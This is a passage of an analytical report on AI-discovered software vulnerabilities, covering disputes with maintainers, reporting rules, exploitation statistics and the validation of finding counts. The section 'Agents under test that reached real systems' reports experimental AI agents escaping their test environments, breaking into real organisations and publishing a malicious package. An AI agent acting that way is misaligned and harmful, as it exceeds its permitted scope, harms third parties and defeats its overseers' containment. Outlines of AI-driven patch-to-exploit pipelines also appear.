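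Who gets to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability also depends partly on who issues the CVE. curl's team issues its own CVEs, but other projects may find that an outsider has issued and scored one for their code.

### FFmpeg and Google's Big Sleep

FFmpeg is a mostly volunteer project whose code decodes video in browsers, phones and streaming services. On August 8, Niedermayer (2025), in *fuzzer and security issues*, told his fellow FFmpeg developers that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, listed 57 open issues in their code, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. He added that new issues were arriving faster and helping to delay version 8.0. "Fully AI" reports had also begun to arrive from Big Sleep, an AI agent from Project Zero and Google DeepMind that searches open-source code for flaws.

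One flaw Big Sleep found was in FFmpeg's decoder for SANM, an animation format from LucasArts games of the 1990s. The decoder can store a frame and draw it again later. According to the flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), a malformed frame could make the decoder release the memory holding the stored frame and then write four bytes into it. That write might corrupt the program's records of its own memory.

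According to the same record, FFmpeg could trigger the flaw just by checking whether a file was in this format, so the victim didn't need to own an old game. An attacker could upload a crafted file to a site that uses FFmpeg to inspect videos, provided the site's build included the decoder. The test cases that Niedermayer (2025) names in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, his proposed fix, are animation files, the kind of input an outsider would supply. So the best-known dispute over AI-found bugs was about a crash that could also happen outside a harness.

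Niedermayer proposed the fix on August 21, and the project merged a version of it less than four hours later. FFmpeg's *avcodec/sanm* (2025), the log of that change, credits Big Sleep with finding the bug and shows that another developer, Manuel Lauss, had replaced part of the first draft with a stricter version that rejects replay commands of any unexpected size. The fix went into version 8.0. On October 6 Google published the CVE, which it had issued itself, with a severity score of 8.7 ("high").

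The public argument began at the end of October. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, collects the posts from FFmpeg's account on X. FFmpeg wrote that it took security very seriously, but asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix what it found. Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* summarizes FFmpeg's demand as a choice between funding the project and ending the bug reports. PiunikaWeb (2025) says the reports came without patches, and that Google had marked most of the flaws low or medium.

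Press accounts made the bug sound more trivial than it was. Rudra writes that it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. In remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, a list of FFmpeg's changes, nearly the same phrase describes a new decoding feature that Lauss added on November 4 to blur the edge of a visual effect. The reporters probably confused the two. Big Sleep also found a second flaw in the decoder, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-59730* describes as decoded data that can be larger than its buffer. Rudra doesn't say which flaw FFmpeg meant.

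Google bases its case on the policy that Willis had announced in July. Project Zero gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they meet the deadline, the full report becomes public 30 days after the fix reaches users; otherwise it becomes public on the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). The 2025 trial, which also covers Big Sleep, added an early notice. About a week after reporting a flaw, Google publishes the name of the project, the product and the dates, but no technical details. Willis admits that the notice may be unwelcome noise for makers whose code nobody else ships. But many companies ship copies of FFmpeg, and the notice is meant for them.

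The deadline did little harm here, since FFmpeg had fixed the flaw ten weeks before the quarrel. The steady arrival of reports, which Niedermayer had complained about in August, better explains the anger. "Slop" is unfair to the finding, which was real and could be triggered by a crafted file. It is less unfair to Google's scoring, which rated the possible harm to confidentiality and integrity as high and the harm to availability as none. The Linux company Red Hat, in its own entry for *CVE-2025-59734*, considers availability the main concern. It also expands SANM to "Scaleable Adaptive Network Management", which has nothing to do with game animations. People downstream were evidently acting on the entry without knowing what the code was for.

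Google kept the policy, and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the running list of early notices, was still growing in November 2026. But finders now send more patches. This shift had started before the quarrel. On the day the CVE came out, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that CodeMender, its agent for repairing code, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. In July 2026 Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced that Google was combining CodeMender with OSS-Fuzz, and conceded that finding more flaws adds to maintainers' burden. Google has also funded efforts to help maintainers turn AI findings into fixes.

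Anthropic got a warmer reception in April 2026, when it sent FFmpeg fixes for a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes the project's account on X as saying "there are real patches they sent". Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit. FFmpeg thanked Anthropic anyway, yet it scolded another company over a bug rated high, which suggests that the volunteers cared more about the work of fixing a bug than about its severity rating.

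### The reporting rules of 2026

GitHub's bounty programme has become stricter about proof. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* describes the rules that Jarom Brown, a GitHub security engineer, set out in May. Reporters must check AI-assisted findings themselves and include a working proof of concept that shows how an attacker could exploit the flaw and what concrete harm would follow. GitHub publishes a list of findings that don't qualify, and anyone who submits one may lose standing on HackerOne, where GitHub receives reports.

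Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people keep finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. He told people who report bugs to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the AI did.

Duplicate reports weaken the case for handling reports in secret. Jeremy Stanley, who works on the cloud software OpenStack, wrote in April that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as easy for others to find, and to stop keeping such flaws confidential (quoted in Walton, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). A finder using the name ROI AI objected on the same list, saying it would not have reported a serious OpenStack bug had it known the bug would be made public (quoted in Bachmeyer, 2026, who had come to regard ROI AI as a "slop machine"). The objection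 still has some force, because two honest finders using the same tool show only that an attacker could find the flaw, while a public report reveals it to attackers who may not have found it.

curl has accepted that risk for its lesser flaws. Since October 26, reporters have had to post anything of low or medium severity as an ordinary public issue on GitHub, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Maintainers first mark a suspected vulnerability for assessment. They then label it low or medium, or decide that it is just a bug, and anyone may argue with them in the open. A CVE and an advisory follow only for confirmed vulnerabilities, with publication timed to the release that contains the fix.

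Stenberg calls the change a survival strategy. The project had already refused all vulnerability reports during July so that its maintainers could rest. He admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He is less worried that reporters will post a serious flaw in public by mistake, and notes that the team could quickly judge over 90% of recent submissions to be below high severity.

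Under curl's procedure, there is much less reason to argue over whether a harness-only crash counts as a vulnerability. The tester can report the overflow, say that no affected program is known, and leave the rating to people who know the library. The worst outcome is that everyone considers the flaw minor until an attacker finds a web server that exposes it.

### Is a patch a fair thing to ask for?

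A patch saves the maintainer work only if it is correct. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Wheeler warns readers not to assume that AI can fix every flaw. He cites a study by the password-manager company 1Password of flaws that needed non-trivial changes in several places. AI agents fully repaired 26.0% of them without materially changing how the program behaved, and in 53.9% of cases they left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or both.

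Critics found that some of that study's prompts told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. By the critics' count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the agents had been given, but they say this figure is far too generous, since a patch can stop one attack and leave the flaw open to another. *PatchBench*, a later test on a wider range of flaws in C and C++, required a real repair and took steps against agents that had memorised the original fix. Agents succeeded about half the time. The best one solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks went unsolved by any agent.

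At those rates a maintainer can't merge an AI-written patch without understanding the flaw, and by then may be able to write the fix without it. Stenberg still wants the patches because, he says, even an imperfect one shows the team what the reporter thinks is wrong. That seems right when the reporter has tested the patch and can discuss it, but someone who sends fifty patches they haven't read only gives maintainers patches to review instead of fixes to write.

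### When the proof assumes a break-in

Some reports include a PoC that runs but describe no attack. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, an essay by a developer who posts as defnull, gives four examples from reports the developer received. In one, a web application serves files from a public folder, and an attacker can read the system's list of user accounts if someone has already put a link to it in that folder. Another requires an application's author to put visitors' text straight into response headers and the server software to break the rules for headers. In each case, the attack depends on someone else's mistake, and the software under review behaves correctly.

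The example closest to a harness-only crash involves an internal function that fails on malformed text. The report claimed that an attacker could use this failure to take a service offline. Its PoC called the function directly, skipping the checks that normally surround it. The failure was real, but the report gave no way to trigger it through a public function.

The remaining example is less clear-cut. A server stores data in cookies, signs them with a secret key, and reads them back with a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data. A thief with a signing key can ordinarily forge cookies, and here can also run commands on the server. defnull rightly counts the stolen key as a separate breach. But the essay makes an exception for bugs that drastically increase the harm from another common bug, and this design looks like a candidate. Even for such bugs, defnull thinks a public issue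 is usually enough and a CVE unnecessary.

In defnull's experience, AI tools invent such conditions most often when asked to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. This is one developer's impression, but curl's team describes similar reports that rely on option combinations no real program uses.

For the 64-byte function, whether a condition is fabricated depends on the documentation. If the function is documented to accept records of any length, a program that passes it a visitor's long record is using it normally. If the documented limit is 64 bytes, a reporter who supposes such a program is assuming that another developer has made a mistake, and the report should go to that developer.

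### What a proof-of-concept rule can filter

Requiring a PoC does stop reports in which a model hallucinated a flaw and nobody ran anything. Stenberg also asks for a reproducer because the project needs one anyway, to turn into a test that keeps the bug from returning.

Requiring a PoC does not filter out harness-only bugs, which come with one by definition. The tester's small program will overflow the buffer every time a maintainer runs it. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that Google's bounty for open-source software began asking for better proof, such as reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, in response to invented triggers and trivial bugs. But OSS-Fuzz runs harnesses, and the audit by Sheng and colleagues found that some of those are faulty. Reproduction there is better evidence than a crash in a reporter's own harness, but it does not show that the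 bug can be triggered outside a harness.

GitHub's demand for concrete harm goes further. It suits GitHub, which runs the service its bounty covers, because a reporter can test an attack on that service. A library has no single deployment to attack, so the same demand would require the finder to search other people's software for a program that can be attacked through the bug. Large companies could do that, but a student who has found a real overflow might give up, and the overflow would remain unfixed. A rule that required complete attacks would also exclude sandbox escapes of the kind Mozilla fixes without waiting for the rest of the attack.

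defnull's checklist asks for something more modest. The reporter should either demonstrate the whole attack under realistic conditions or explain how each condition could come about, by accident or through an attacker. For a library, a reporter could meet this with a PoC that calls only public functions in documented ways, plus the name of one real program that hands them data from outside. A tester who can name the web server has a vulnerability and should report it privately. A tester who has only the harness has a bug, and honesty requires saying that no path is known.

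Where to report a bug seen only in a harness depends on the function. A crash in an internal function behind several checks can go straight to the public tracker. An overflow in a public function that takes raw data is riskier to post, because someone may already run a program that makes it exploitable. A short private note takes the maintainers a few minutes, as long as the tester doesn't send dozens in a week.

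## How often are AI-found flaws used in real attacks?

Suppose the tester reports the overflow privately, and the library's developers fix it and publish a CVE. Attackers can now read about the flaw, but whether they use it depends on what they want, what other ways they have to break in and how quickly companies install the fix. Researchers can't learn this from a test environment, so they compare lists of AI-found flaws with records of real attacks.

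### Fourteen out of 1,061

In July, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which flaws attackers use, published *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity traced 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence of real attacks for 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% for all CVEs in the first half of the year. Garrity sees no sign in the data that AI-found flaws are inherently more likely to be attacked than others.

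The 1,061 come from two lists. Garrity started one in April, after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a coalition of companies access to Mythos Preview. He looks for credits to Anthropic in CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's public ledger, and reads other advisories by hand, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The other is from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which also tracks AI-assisted discoveries. Both lists rely on somebody having mentioned the AI, and the label "AI-assisted" doesn't show how much of the work the AI did.

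Garrity then checked the CVEs against VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue draws on many sources, and in the first half of 2026, 79 of them were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines, which it calls canaries, to watch for attacks. Attackers used four of the 14 AI-found flaws against these machines.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of the study, lists the affected products, which include Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel, the message-handling server Apache ActiveMQ and the publishing platform Ghost. The list doesn't identify individual flaws, so it's unclear from the list whether the Linux entry is the flaw known as Copy Fail.

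By July, 126 of the findings Anthropic had reported through Glasswing had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one of them. By November 9, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, of which two (0.45%) had been used in attacks. That percentage is based on so few cases that one more exploited CVE would raise it by half.

### Comparing flaws of the same age

The 1.3% and 1.4% rates aren't directly comparable because VulnCheck calculated them differently. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the half-year, 495, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same months. Many of the 495 were much older, including 148 for which the evidence appeared more than a year after publication.

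Leaving those 148 out lowers the 1.4% to about 1.0%, and leaving out the flaws published in late 2025 would lower it further. Most of the AI-found flaws are probably recent, because AI tools have only lately become good at finding them. Attackers may therefore be using AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other flaws of the same age. But 14 cases are too few to establish that either, since any underlying rate from about 0.7% to 2.2% could produce 14 by chance.

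A flaw's age matters because attacks often come months after publication. Among flaws that attackers used, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. A CVE published in June therefore had little chance of appearing in a July count, and Garrity expects the figures for recent flaws to grow.

The fall from 120 to 80 days could mean that attackers are working faster. It could also be a side effect of the growth in new CVEs, which rose by 45% over the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. When more of the available flaws are new, attackers will use more new ones even if their habits haven't changed. Garrity's other figures don't show attackers speeding up. Attackers used about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, in line with his figures for 2024 and 2025, and the share with evidence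 of attacks on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Exploitation rates depend on who is counting. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 239 for the same period, and 82 for the official US list, which CISA keeps. Google's threat intelligence team recorded 141 between January and August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that, by Google's count, attackers used 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws is nearly six times as high, but much of the difference comes from the counting, so it doesn't show that AI-found flaws are nearly six times as dangerous as others.

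Some attacks don't appear on any list. VulnCheck's canaries recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 flaws, and only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Canaries are good at catching criminals who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine, but they are unlikely to catch a spy who uses a flaw once against one ministry, or an attack that only works when someone opens a document. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), thinks it more likely that AI isn't yet good enough at finding important new flaws than that attackers are secretly using it to find new flaws on a large scale.

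The number of AI-found CVEs is uncertain too. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* calls CVE publication "a deeply human process", in which people argue over what deserves an entry. curl's maintainers, for example, decided that most of the OSS Scanner reports they assessed were not vulnerabilities. A project with looser criteria would have published more CVEs, which would have lowered the exploitation rate. Google adds that CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, and that cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE.

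Lists of AI-found flaws that are built from credits are also biased, because researchers who report a flaw may mention that they used AI, but criminals would not. These lists therefore consist largely of flaws that somebody was trying to get fixed. The software's maker often has a patch ready before attackers hear of the problem, which should lower the share of listed flaws used in real attacks.

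### Use is not exploitability

If the company with the web server installs the library's fix the day before an attacker finishes an exploit, the overflow never enters VulnCheck's catalogue, even though it was exploitable. The rate also stays low when attackers already have a dependable way into a popular product, because they have little need for a second.

Flashpoint collected 21,667 vulnerability disclosures in the first half of 2026, and about 4,100 of them (19%) already had public or functional exploit code. That is roughly 17 times the number of flaws it recorded in attacks. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* lists public exploits for AI-found flaws in Windows that appeared two, three and eight days after disclosure, but a public exploit is not evidence of an attack.

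Public exploit code does not always work. In August the security company Wiz used AI to find a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and the next day confirmed that an attacker with no account could run code on the website system Drupal. Details leaked around the time of the October patch, partly because another firm mistakenly published a video of its own attack, according to the account quoted by Willison (2026). Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of supposed proof-of-concept exploits for the patched PHP flaws then appeared online that did nothing, and defenders had to check each one. Counting published exploits would have made the flaws look far easier to use than they were.

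Garrity goes further than his data when he calls AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". The 1.3% rate could mean that most of the flaws were harmless, or that many were serious but developers fixed them in time. VulnCheck's business also depends on the idea that records of attacks matter more than the number of disclosures. Half of the flaws that Google judged likely to be AI-found allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at important infrastructure, so the difference doesn't show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous bugs, though it does make the flaws harder to dismiss as trivial.

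### From an AI's report to an attack in four days

CVE-2026-1731 is the clearest case of attackers using an AI-found flaw. Hacktron's AI research agent found it in BeyondTrust software that companies use for remote support and administrator access. The flaw let anyone who could reach the product run commands on it without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more within seven days. The attackers gained higher privileges, stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

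An attacker exploiting this flaw didn't have to control memory or guess addresses, so compiler-inserted canaries and ASLR offered no protection. Remote-access products also have to accept outside connections, so a flaw in one is very likely to be reachable. A memory bug in a library takes much more work to become this useful to an attacker. Google still calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

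### Attackers with their own AI

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit, or are ready to exploit, before the software's maker knows about it. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. It bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, by using an exception that a developer had written into the code. An attacker still needed a valid username and password.

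Google has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit. Its published evidence is mostly about the exploit script, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented CVSS score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. However, Google notes that language models are good at spotting this kind of contradiction, which fuzzers miss because it doesn't cause a crash.

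The attack may never have happened. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered with the attack. Attackers, like bug hunters, evidently have trouble turning a test result into something that works elsewhere. Google found that some were trying out AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test environments, apparently to make their attacks more reliable before launching them.

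Attackers have had more visible success with n-days, which are flaws that already have a fix but remain open on systems where it hasn't been installed. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026) explains that a patch shows which lines of code changed, so an AI has far less to read than when searching for an unknown flaw. In November, Google reported finding an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers run the whole sequence without a person involved.

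The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had broken into real systems, though not necessarily with exploit_agent working unaided. A note in exploit_agent's settings called it a pilot. Another of Google's examples involved PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Attackers exploited two of its flaws together in late August, and within a day researchers had used AI to make working exploits. Four days later, an attacker who had probably used AI struck hundreds of organisations, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026).

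The patch for the 64-byte function protects the web server once the company installs it, but until then an attacker can use AI tools like these to find the flaw from the patch. Google suspects that attacks based on patches explain much of the growth in exploitation during 2026, but says only that it is "possible" that AI is the reason.

### Agents under test that reached real systems

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and, without any criminal's help, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the agents used exposed credentials as well as software vulnerabilities, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). The target was a working company, not an unguarded simulated network. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably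 carried it out, so its defenders had noticed the attack, but not in time to keep the agents out.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious package that Mythos 5 made for PyPI, the public repository of Python software, ran on 15 systems. A package attack works by getting someone's computer to download and run untrusted code, so stack canaries and address randomisation do not stop it.

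These break-ins are better evidence that agents can get into real organisations than that they can defeat well-hardened software. Some of them also aren't counted in any exploitation rate. A leaked password has no CVE, so VulnCheck's count doesn't include a break-in that relied on one, however much damage it did.

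## What do counts of validated findings say about AI cyber capability?

Suppose a company announces that its agent has found 500 validated vulnerabilities, including the overflow in the 64-byte function. In that total, the overflow counts as much as a login bypass that lets strangers take over a server. To judge the agent's capability, readers need to know who checked the 500 findings, what they checked for, and how much searching the agent did to find them.

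### The 500 findings of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported using it to find and validate more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model the latest versions of the projects and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers, without special instructions. They focused on memory corruption because it is fairly easy to check. The model then critiqued the crashes it had found, removed duplicates and re-ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers checked the first findings, and outside researchers joined them as the number grew. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), either an Anthropic researcher or an outside researcher validated each finding.

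That is a much better check than the model's own assessment. But Anthropic employed or recruited all the checkers, and it had only begun to report the flaws, so few maintainers had judged them. The announcement also doesn't specify who rated the flaws as high severity or what scale they used.

Two weeks later, Malcolm (2026) posted *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had named three of its findings, in the document processor Ghostscript, the smart-card tool OpenSC and the image library cgif. Malcolm found no CVE for any of them, and the fixes for two had not yet appeared in a release. He wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about the flaws' importance, and whether the other findings lacked CVEs too.

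Schwartz (2026) replied by citing the note that accompanied OpenSC's fix. The fix replaced `strcat`, a function that joins pieces of text without checking whether they fit, which the note called "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz concluded that the developers thought the change pointless and made it only to stop the reports. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits the note's tone. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe working PoCs for Ghostscript and cgif, but none for OpenSC.

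A missing CVE is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless. Ghostscript's fix refers to a bug report that its developers kept private, which may mean they took the flaw seriously. Malcolm's question still exposed a gap in the evidence, because outsiders could examine only three of the 500 findings and it was unclear how the maintainers viewed at least one of them.

Mozilla's assessment of Opus 4.6's findings is more informative because Mozilla makes Firefox. All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent were real, but Anthropic credits the model with 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The total therefore depends on whether it includes all bugs, only vulnerabilities, or only high-severity vulnerabilities.

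### From 198 reviewed reports to "thousands"

In April, Carlini and colleagues claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. Contractors had manually reviewed 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. If that held for the rest, Mythos Preview would have found more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones, though the team acknowledged that it couldn't be certain.

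The 198 reviewed reports were probably not typical of the thousands that nobody had reviewed, because Anthropic was sending its most severe findings to reviewers first. This is a bigger weakness than the sample's size, since with 198 randomly chosen reports the true agreement rate would likely be between roughly 84% and 93%. Outsiders couldn't check much. A week after the announcement, VulnCheck found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, 40 of them credited to its researchers and only one explicitly to Project Glasswing.

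The agreement rate has held up in a larger sample. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) reported on 1,868 findings that outside security firms had reviewed. The models' severity ratings matched the firms' exactly for 88.0% of them and were within one level for 97.9%. Agreement was lower for the findings the models rated critical, with the firms agreeing on 170 of 302. The firms rated 189 findings critical in total, including a few that the models had rated lower, so the models' count was about 60% too high by the firms' standard. Most of the overall agreement comes from 1,079 findings that both sides rated high.

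The 1,868 are also a selected group, because they include only reviewed findings that reached Anthropic's public ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe ones. Of the findings in this group that the models had rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% at those levels. But Anthropic's Project Glasswing update of May 22 covered all findings with those ratings that had been reviewed by then, and reviewers kept only 62.4% at those levels. They rejected 9.4% as invalid and lowered the rest. Much of the gap is more likely due to downgraded findings seldom reaching the ledger than to the models getting better at rating severity since May.

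Maintainers have been harsher than the contractors. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger's ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity doesn't give the number of findings behind these percentages. Anthropic says that maintainers apply their own rules, which the model doesn't have when it assigns a rating. That is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that nobody can tell from the model's ratings how many vulnerabilities are severe.

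### Project Glasswing from candidate to patch

Anthropic publishes running totals from its search for flaws in open-source software. The table compares May with November, when the totals also included findings from other Claude models. The May figures for reported and patched flaws of all severities come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the dashboard as of May 22. The May review figures cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical.

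| Stage | May, high or critical | May, all severities | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the models | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

By November, human reviewers had checked about one finding in six and judged 94.2% of those valid. But Anthropic's definition of a true positive is broad. It includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer probably won't fix because they fall outside the project's threat model or affect code that attackers can't usually reach. The overflow in the 64-byte function would qualify even if every known program rejected long records first. The 94.2% is therefore good evidence that the models rarely invent bugs, but it is a poor measure of how many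 of the bugs an attacker could use. Anthropic calls the number only "one proxy for impact" and considers patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that contractors were validating every report before Anthropic sent it, and promised to announce any change. By November, Anthropic had sent most of its reports (3,225 of 5,087) without an outside check, some at maintainers' request, and it warned that these may contain false positives. Thousands of findings that reviewers had judged valid remained unreported because Anthropic and its reviewers lacked the capacity to send them.

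Few of the reported flaws have a known patch. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons: most of the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a flaw remained, some projects fix flaws without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the oldest reports. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by May 22, at least 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The totals don't show whether the remaining flaws are waiting because maintainers are overworked or because they consider the flaws too minor to fix soon.

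In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the small number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's ledger holds fingerprints of the unpublished reports, but these can't show that a report is correct, so his objection will remain valid until the details are published.

In the details public by September, Garrity counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger, against 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn and two it had marked as duplicates, so he doubted the company's claim of 91.4% true positives at that time. But this comparison overrepresents withdrawals, because deleting an entry can take far less time than fixing a bug. The 245 withdrawals were 9% of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is compatible with Anthropic's figure, although most entries were still awaiting a fix and Anthropic could withdraw more.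 Garrity's complaint about inconsistent records is harder to answer. The dashboard gave 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202, and the dashboard's separate lists of advisories didn't match each other either.

Anthropic's most widely quoted total, more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, is even less well supported. At the start of the May update, Anthropic attributes them to itself and about 50 partner organisations, and later to the partners alone. If the total includes Anthropic's own 6,202, over half of it consists of the model's estimates. If not, it consists of whatever each partner chose to count. Cloudflare, one of the partners, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Cloudflare also has to fix those bugs, so it has less reason to exaggerate than a finder seeking credit, but the update doesn't describe how the other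 partners counted.

### What companies did with XBOW's reports

In an earlier case, the owners of the affected systems judged whether the findings were valid. In 2025, an AI agent from the security company XBOW reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and reward reports of security flaws. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent worked automatically on live websites, usually without source code, and XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submitting it.

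XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and published what became of them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted, not yet fixed) | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (no fix required) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The outcomes contradict the same post's claim that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue. Companies accepted 433 of the 886 reports with a verdict, or 49%. Adding duplicates, which are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first, raises the share to 72%. Only 15% had led to a fix by the time XBOW published the figures. Duplicates are evidence of skill at finding flaws, but they don't improve a company's security. A flaw in the "triaged" group may be real and still open, since XBOW says most of these reports went to programmes that acknowledged the problem and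 took it no further.

XBOW also says that many of the informative reports broke particular rules, such as a programme's refusal to consider flaws in third-party software. These reports are therefore weaker evidence against the agent, but that doesn't make them useful to the companies, whose staff still had to read them. Elastic, a software company that runs its own programme on HackerOne, estimates that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. In 2026 it saw a huge increase in AI-generated reports, and its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they close as informative or not applicable.

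### Counts that are too high or too low

Weak validation and easy targets both inflate a count of findings. A mediocre tool can find dozens of crashes in an untested library, while a single finding in a heavily tested project may take great skill. NOVA's 14,090 findings, for example, came from 3,915 projects, many of them small packages. The count depends just as much on what qualifies as a vulnerability. In one batch of reports, curl's maintainers found a real problem in 91% but a vulnerability in 11%, so the choice of standard could change the count about eightfold for the same model.

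Other errors make the model look weaker than it is. Finders can't publish the details of a flaw until developers have fixed it, so in April Anthropic could discuss fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found with Mythos Preview. Since then, the number of reviewers has limited the totals at least as much as the model's ability has, so a monthly rise in the reviewed count may come from a better model or from more reviewers.

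Small budgets also limit the counts. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings in addition to the flaw that crashes machines over the network. Their search of FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. A government or a large criminal group could spend much more on a single target, but the gain from doing so is uncertain, since several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working remote exploit.

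Finally, counts treat each flaw separately, so they don't measure the ability to chain flaws together. Anthropic has nearly a dozen Linux exploits built from chains of flaws. These would add at most a few dozen findings to a total of 37,966, but they are much stronger evidence of a dangerous ability than a few dozen ordinary crashes.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their sizes vary between announcements, so readers can't tell from Anthropic's 37,966 and NOVA's 14,090 which system is better at finding flaws. They can't use VulnCheck's 1.3% to correct the totals either, because it measures use in attacks rather than exploitability.

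### Two models on the same test

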